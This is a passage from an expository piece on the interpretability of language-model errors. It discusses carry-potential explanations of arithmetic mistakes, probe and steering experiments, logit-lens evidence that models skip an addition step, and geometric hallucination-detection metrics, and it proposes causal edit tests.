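The fitted $\sigma$ for sums of three numbers was about 0.05, which makes the chance of a wrong carry 42% when the potential is 0.01 from a whole number, 16% at 0.05, about 2% at 0.10 and almost zero at 0.20. On this account, the column was riskier than most, but the model should still get about 98% of similar columns right, so the account doesn't explain why this one went wrong.

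The word "noise" can obscure this gap. Decoding always selected the top-scoring token, so rerunning a problem should produce the same error. The noise in the formula stands for whatever makes the model's estimate differ from the true potential on a particular problem, and a full explanation would identify that cause.

### How strong is the evidence for slipping?

As predicted, off-by-one errors were common near whole-number potentials and rare halfway between them, and the formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The fitted $\sigma$ was 0.05 when adding three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

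In the worked example, the model added a false carry, which favours an account in which its estimate can err in either direction. A simpler explanation, that the model used only the next one or two columns, might account for some of the results, since it would also put most mistakes near whole numbers, where distant columns decide the carry. But ignoring columns can only make the estimate too small, so the model would miss carries and never add false ones.

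The evidence that the carry alone goes wrong is weaker. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the raw sum from the final state and another to read the carry potential. When the digit the model wrote didn't fit the two readings, they replaced it with the digit that did. With some tolerance near whole numbers, this raised digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the correct ones unchanged.

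They describe this as causal validation, but the method replaces the written digit without editing the residual stream, so it shows only what the probes can decode.

A further comparison shows how often each probe was right on the model's errors. When the researchers supplied the true carry, the method corrected 69.3% of wrong digits. A correction requires the raw-sum probe to be right, so that probe failed on about 31% of the errors. When they supplied the true raw sum instead, the method corrected 65.4%, so the carry probe failed on about 35%. These similar failure rates fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that the carry is the main bottleneck. However, on digits the model got right, the carry probe made clearly more mistakes than the raw-sum probe. The best evidence for the carry account is still the errors themselves, 93% of which were off by one at the digit studied.

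Wen and colleagues also tested the geometry with an actual edit. They took the direction from the average state for "4 with a carry of 1" to the average state for "5 with a carry of 2" and steered four final-layer states along it:

| Correct digit | Digit written | Carry potential | Strength at which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.36 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.96 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | +0.3 |
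| 4 | 4 | 1.62 | +0.5 |

Both errors flipped to the correct digit under weaker edits than it took to make the correct answers wrong. This fits the idea that errors lie between clusters, but the test covers only four states on one path, and the description of the experiment includes no random directions or other controls of equal norm.

The choice of direction is a bigger problem. It runs from states that produce 4 to states that produce 5, so it probably includes much of the difference between the output directions for those digits. Moving a final state along that difference would change 4 to 5 whatever had caused the error, much as the sign direction changed minus to plus. The strengths in the table are in effect distances to the boundary along this direction. They show that both errors were near the boundary, but not that a misjudged carry was the reason.

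### When the answer was never computed

In other errors, an intermediate result seems to be missing. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Between the question and the answer, the researchers inserted *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots, which carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute.

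The logit lens was applied at each filler position to find out what the models computed there. In correct answers, the first atomic number (74) tended to appear at early filler dots, the second (6) at later dots, and the sum (80) in the last layers just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two numbers still appeared, but the sum was nearly absent.

They then combined the readings from all the filler positions and the second half of the layers into one ranking of number tokens per question. These are the results with ten dots:

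| Present in the ranking | DeepSeek, correct | DeepSeek, wrong | Kimi, correct | Kimi, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both atomic numbers, in the top two | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Their sum, in the top two | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| Their sum, in the top ten | 54.1% | 15.3% | 46.4% | 14.0% |

The atomic numbers rank higher in wrong answers partly because the sum isn't competing with them for the top two places. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the models usually retrieve both facts and then fail to add them. In a carry error, the state was near the correct cluster and a small shift could move it back, but when the models fail to add, there may be no partly formed answer to shift.

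These percentages may overstate how often the models skipped the addition, though. Only exact matches count, so if a model added inaccurately and got 79 instead of 80, the sum would be counted as absent. It would help to know whether the model's own wrong answer appears where the correct sum should be. The logit lens could also have missed a sum stored in another form. The sum was missing from the top ten even on nearly half of DeepSeek's correct answers, so its absence on a single question is weak evidence that the model never computed it.

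The same method gave a different diagnosis on a task where the models had to name the last letter of a capital city. The city was among DeepSeek's top two word tokens for 58% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. For Kimi, the figures were 58% and 42%. In some of these errors, the models apparently failed to retrieve the city.

Brauer and colleagues tested part of this picture by patching. They replaced what later tokens could read from DeepSeek's filler positions with the values from another question that shared one of the two elements. This tests whether the positions that seem to hold the other atomic number really influence the answer:

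| Positions replaced | Average rise in the donor answer's rank | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 filler positions | 70 places | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 places | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |

The patch in the last row covers more than three times as many positions and has much less effect, so it is a good control for composition. The edits at those positions were probably smaller, since the two runs should differ less where the number isn't present, but that would also fit the claim about where the number is stored.

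The patches support the claim that the atomic numbers at those positions matter. But the models had answered every question in this experiment correctly, so the patches don't test whether a missing sum causes the errors. In a separate experiment with one fact and a number given in the prompt, patches from correct runs into failing ones produced the donor's answer 22% of the time. This didn't repair the errors either, because the donor runs had answered different questions.

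### Detecting errors

Other geometric studies try to tell correct answers from wrong ones without reconstructing the calculation. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) trains a detector on multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers run a language model on a question together with each candidate answer, and the detector picks the candidate whose activations look most like those of a correct answer. It combines three kinds of information:

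- *Motion* is how the state changes from each layer to the next.
- *Region* is which of 128 learned areas the state falls into at the end of the answer.
- *Direction* is which way the state points at six middle-to-late layers, ignoring its length.

"Direction" here describes the state itself. It isn't a direction along which the researchers steer the model to correct a mistake.

With Llama-3.1-8B, a detector trained on the state's location and motion for one set of science questions averaged 75% on benchmarks it hadn't seen. Using motion alone gave 63%, and a linear probe on one layer gave 64%. Adding location evidently helps the detector generalise. But on three of the four fact-checking sets, choosing the answer to which Llama gave the highest probability worked better than the detector (72% against 58% on one set).

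The regions alone are also less informative than the title suggests. A classifier given only the region distinguished correct from incorrect answers with 88% accuracy on a story-completion task, where guessing gives 50%. On a set of expert factual questions it reached 76%, but always choosing the more common label would have given 75%.

A more basic limitation of the study as an explanation of model errors is that the benchmark supplied the wrong answers, which the language model may never have chosen itself. The detector therefore learns how the model's state differs when the model reads a wrong answer, which may not be how it differs when the model makes a mistake. The main experiments remove parts of the detector to see which ones improve its accuracy, but they leave the language model unchanged, so they don't test whether moving a state into another region would change an answer.

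The paper includes a useful control for detection. Before choosing test sets, the team checked how well a rule that always picks the shortest answer would do. They excluded HaluEval because this rule was right 95.9% of the time without using a language model. High scores on HaluEval, including the one reported for HalluSAE, therefore call for some caution.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three published metrics more directly by controlling what was wrong with each response. They wrote responses from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and then made one kind of change at a time, such as altering the number, adding "probably", answering a different question, repeating the response with conflicting numbers, or cutting it short. They ran the text through Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and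 calculated the metrics from the model's activations.

Two of the metrics describe how spread out the states of a response's $m$ tokens are. Put these states in the rows of a matrix $H$, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of $HH^\top$. The *hidden score* and the *matrix entropy* are

$$\text{HS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log \lambda_i, \qquad \text{ME} = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

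For two tokens with states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the hidden score is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If the second state is (1, 0.1) instead, the two states are nearly parallel, and the hidden score falls to −2.3 and the entropy to 0.02. The third metric, the *attention score*, measures how strongly each token attends to itself. None of the three definitions refers to whether an answer is true.

These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each change, with questions about multiplication, history and word counts mixed together:

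| What was wrong with the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged wording | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The metrics barely detected wrong numbers but responded strongly to other changes. An AUROC near zero also indicates a strong response, but in the opposite direction. The hidden score rose when the answer addressed a different question and fell when it repeated itself, so a single threshold can't detect both. These figures somewhat overstate the metrics' performance, because each one comes from the layer that gave the best result.

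On multiplication alone, the hidden score detected the largest errors with an AUROC of 0.92, so the mixture of topics accounts for much of the poor result. Yeats and colleagues corrected for the mixture by comparing each response with six copies in which they changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. The copies have the same topic and wording as the response, so they work like matched controls. For the smallest errors, the AUROCs rose from about 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.96.

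The corrected metrics rate 2438 as a more natural answer to 46 × 53 than its neighbours, but they don't explain why a model would write 2439. The study didn't edit any activations, and as in the detector study, the model hadn't produced the wrong answers itself.

### Turning a description into a prediction

A geometric description becomes a causal explanation when it predicts the result of an edit nobody has made yet. The carry account is specific enough to predict the direction and size of the edit and which answers it should leave unchanged.

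The direction should represent the carry and not a particular pair of digits. We could subtract the average state for a carry of 0 from the average for a carry of 1 within each raw sum, then average these differences over all the raw sums. The answer digit changes from 0 to 1 for one raw sum and from 7 to 8 for another, so much of what is specific to any one pair should cancel. We should compute the direction from correct answers only, at a layer before the last. Wen and colleagues found that the raw sum and carry became much easier to read at layer 24 of 36. Subtracting the direction should change a wrong 9 to 8 in one problem and a wrong 5 to 4 in another, whereas we wouldn't expect the answer-difference direction for 9 and 8 to do both.

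The size of the edit needed to fix an error should depend on how far the model misjudged the carry. Suppose one whole carry corresponds to 10 units along this direction, and the state in the worked example is where a potential of 1.03 would normally put it. An edit of slightly more than 0.3 units should then turn the 9 back into an 8, while a state corresponding to a potential of 1.10 should need slightly more than 1 unit. Edits of the same norms along random and covariance-matched directions should rarely repair these errors.

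The four steered states allow a rough check of this kind, and the result is mixed. The two correct answers had potentials 0.36 and 0.38 away from 2 and flipped at a steering strength of 0.5, so a strength of about 1.35 corresponds to one carry. By this conversion, the model overestimated the potential by about 0.11 in the first error and underestimated it by about 0.22 in the second. With a $\sigma$ of 0.05, an underestimate that large should occur in fewer than one column in 100,000. This doesn't refute the account, because the strengths are approximate and the final layer may not space the states evenly, but the sizes need testing on many more errors.

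The carry account also predicts that a small downward push will leave columns with a potential near 0.5 or 1.5 unchanged. The push shouldn't repair errors in which the model missed a carry, and the raw sum should stay readable. But it should break correct answers whose estimated potential is just above a whole number, because it would remove a carry they need. If it broke correct answers regardless of their potential, it would probably be changing digits through some mechanism other than the carry.

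Testing for a missing sum requires a different edit. For tungsten and carbon (74 + 6), a suitable donor would be a correct run with ytterbium and neon (70 + 10), which has the same total but different parts. If the missing sum causes the error, patching in the donor's late-layer activations at the position just before the answer should produce 80, and a donor with a different total should produce that total instead. Patching only the earlier positions that hold the atomic numbers should have much less effect, because the failing run already had two usable numbers and didn't add them.
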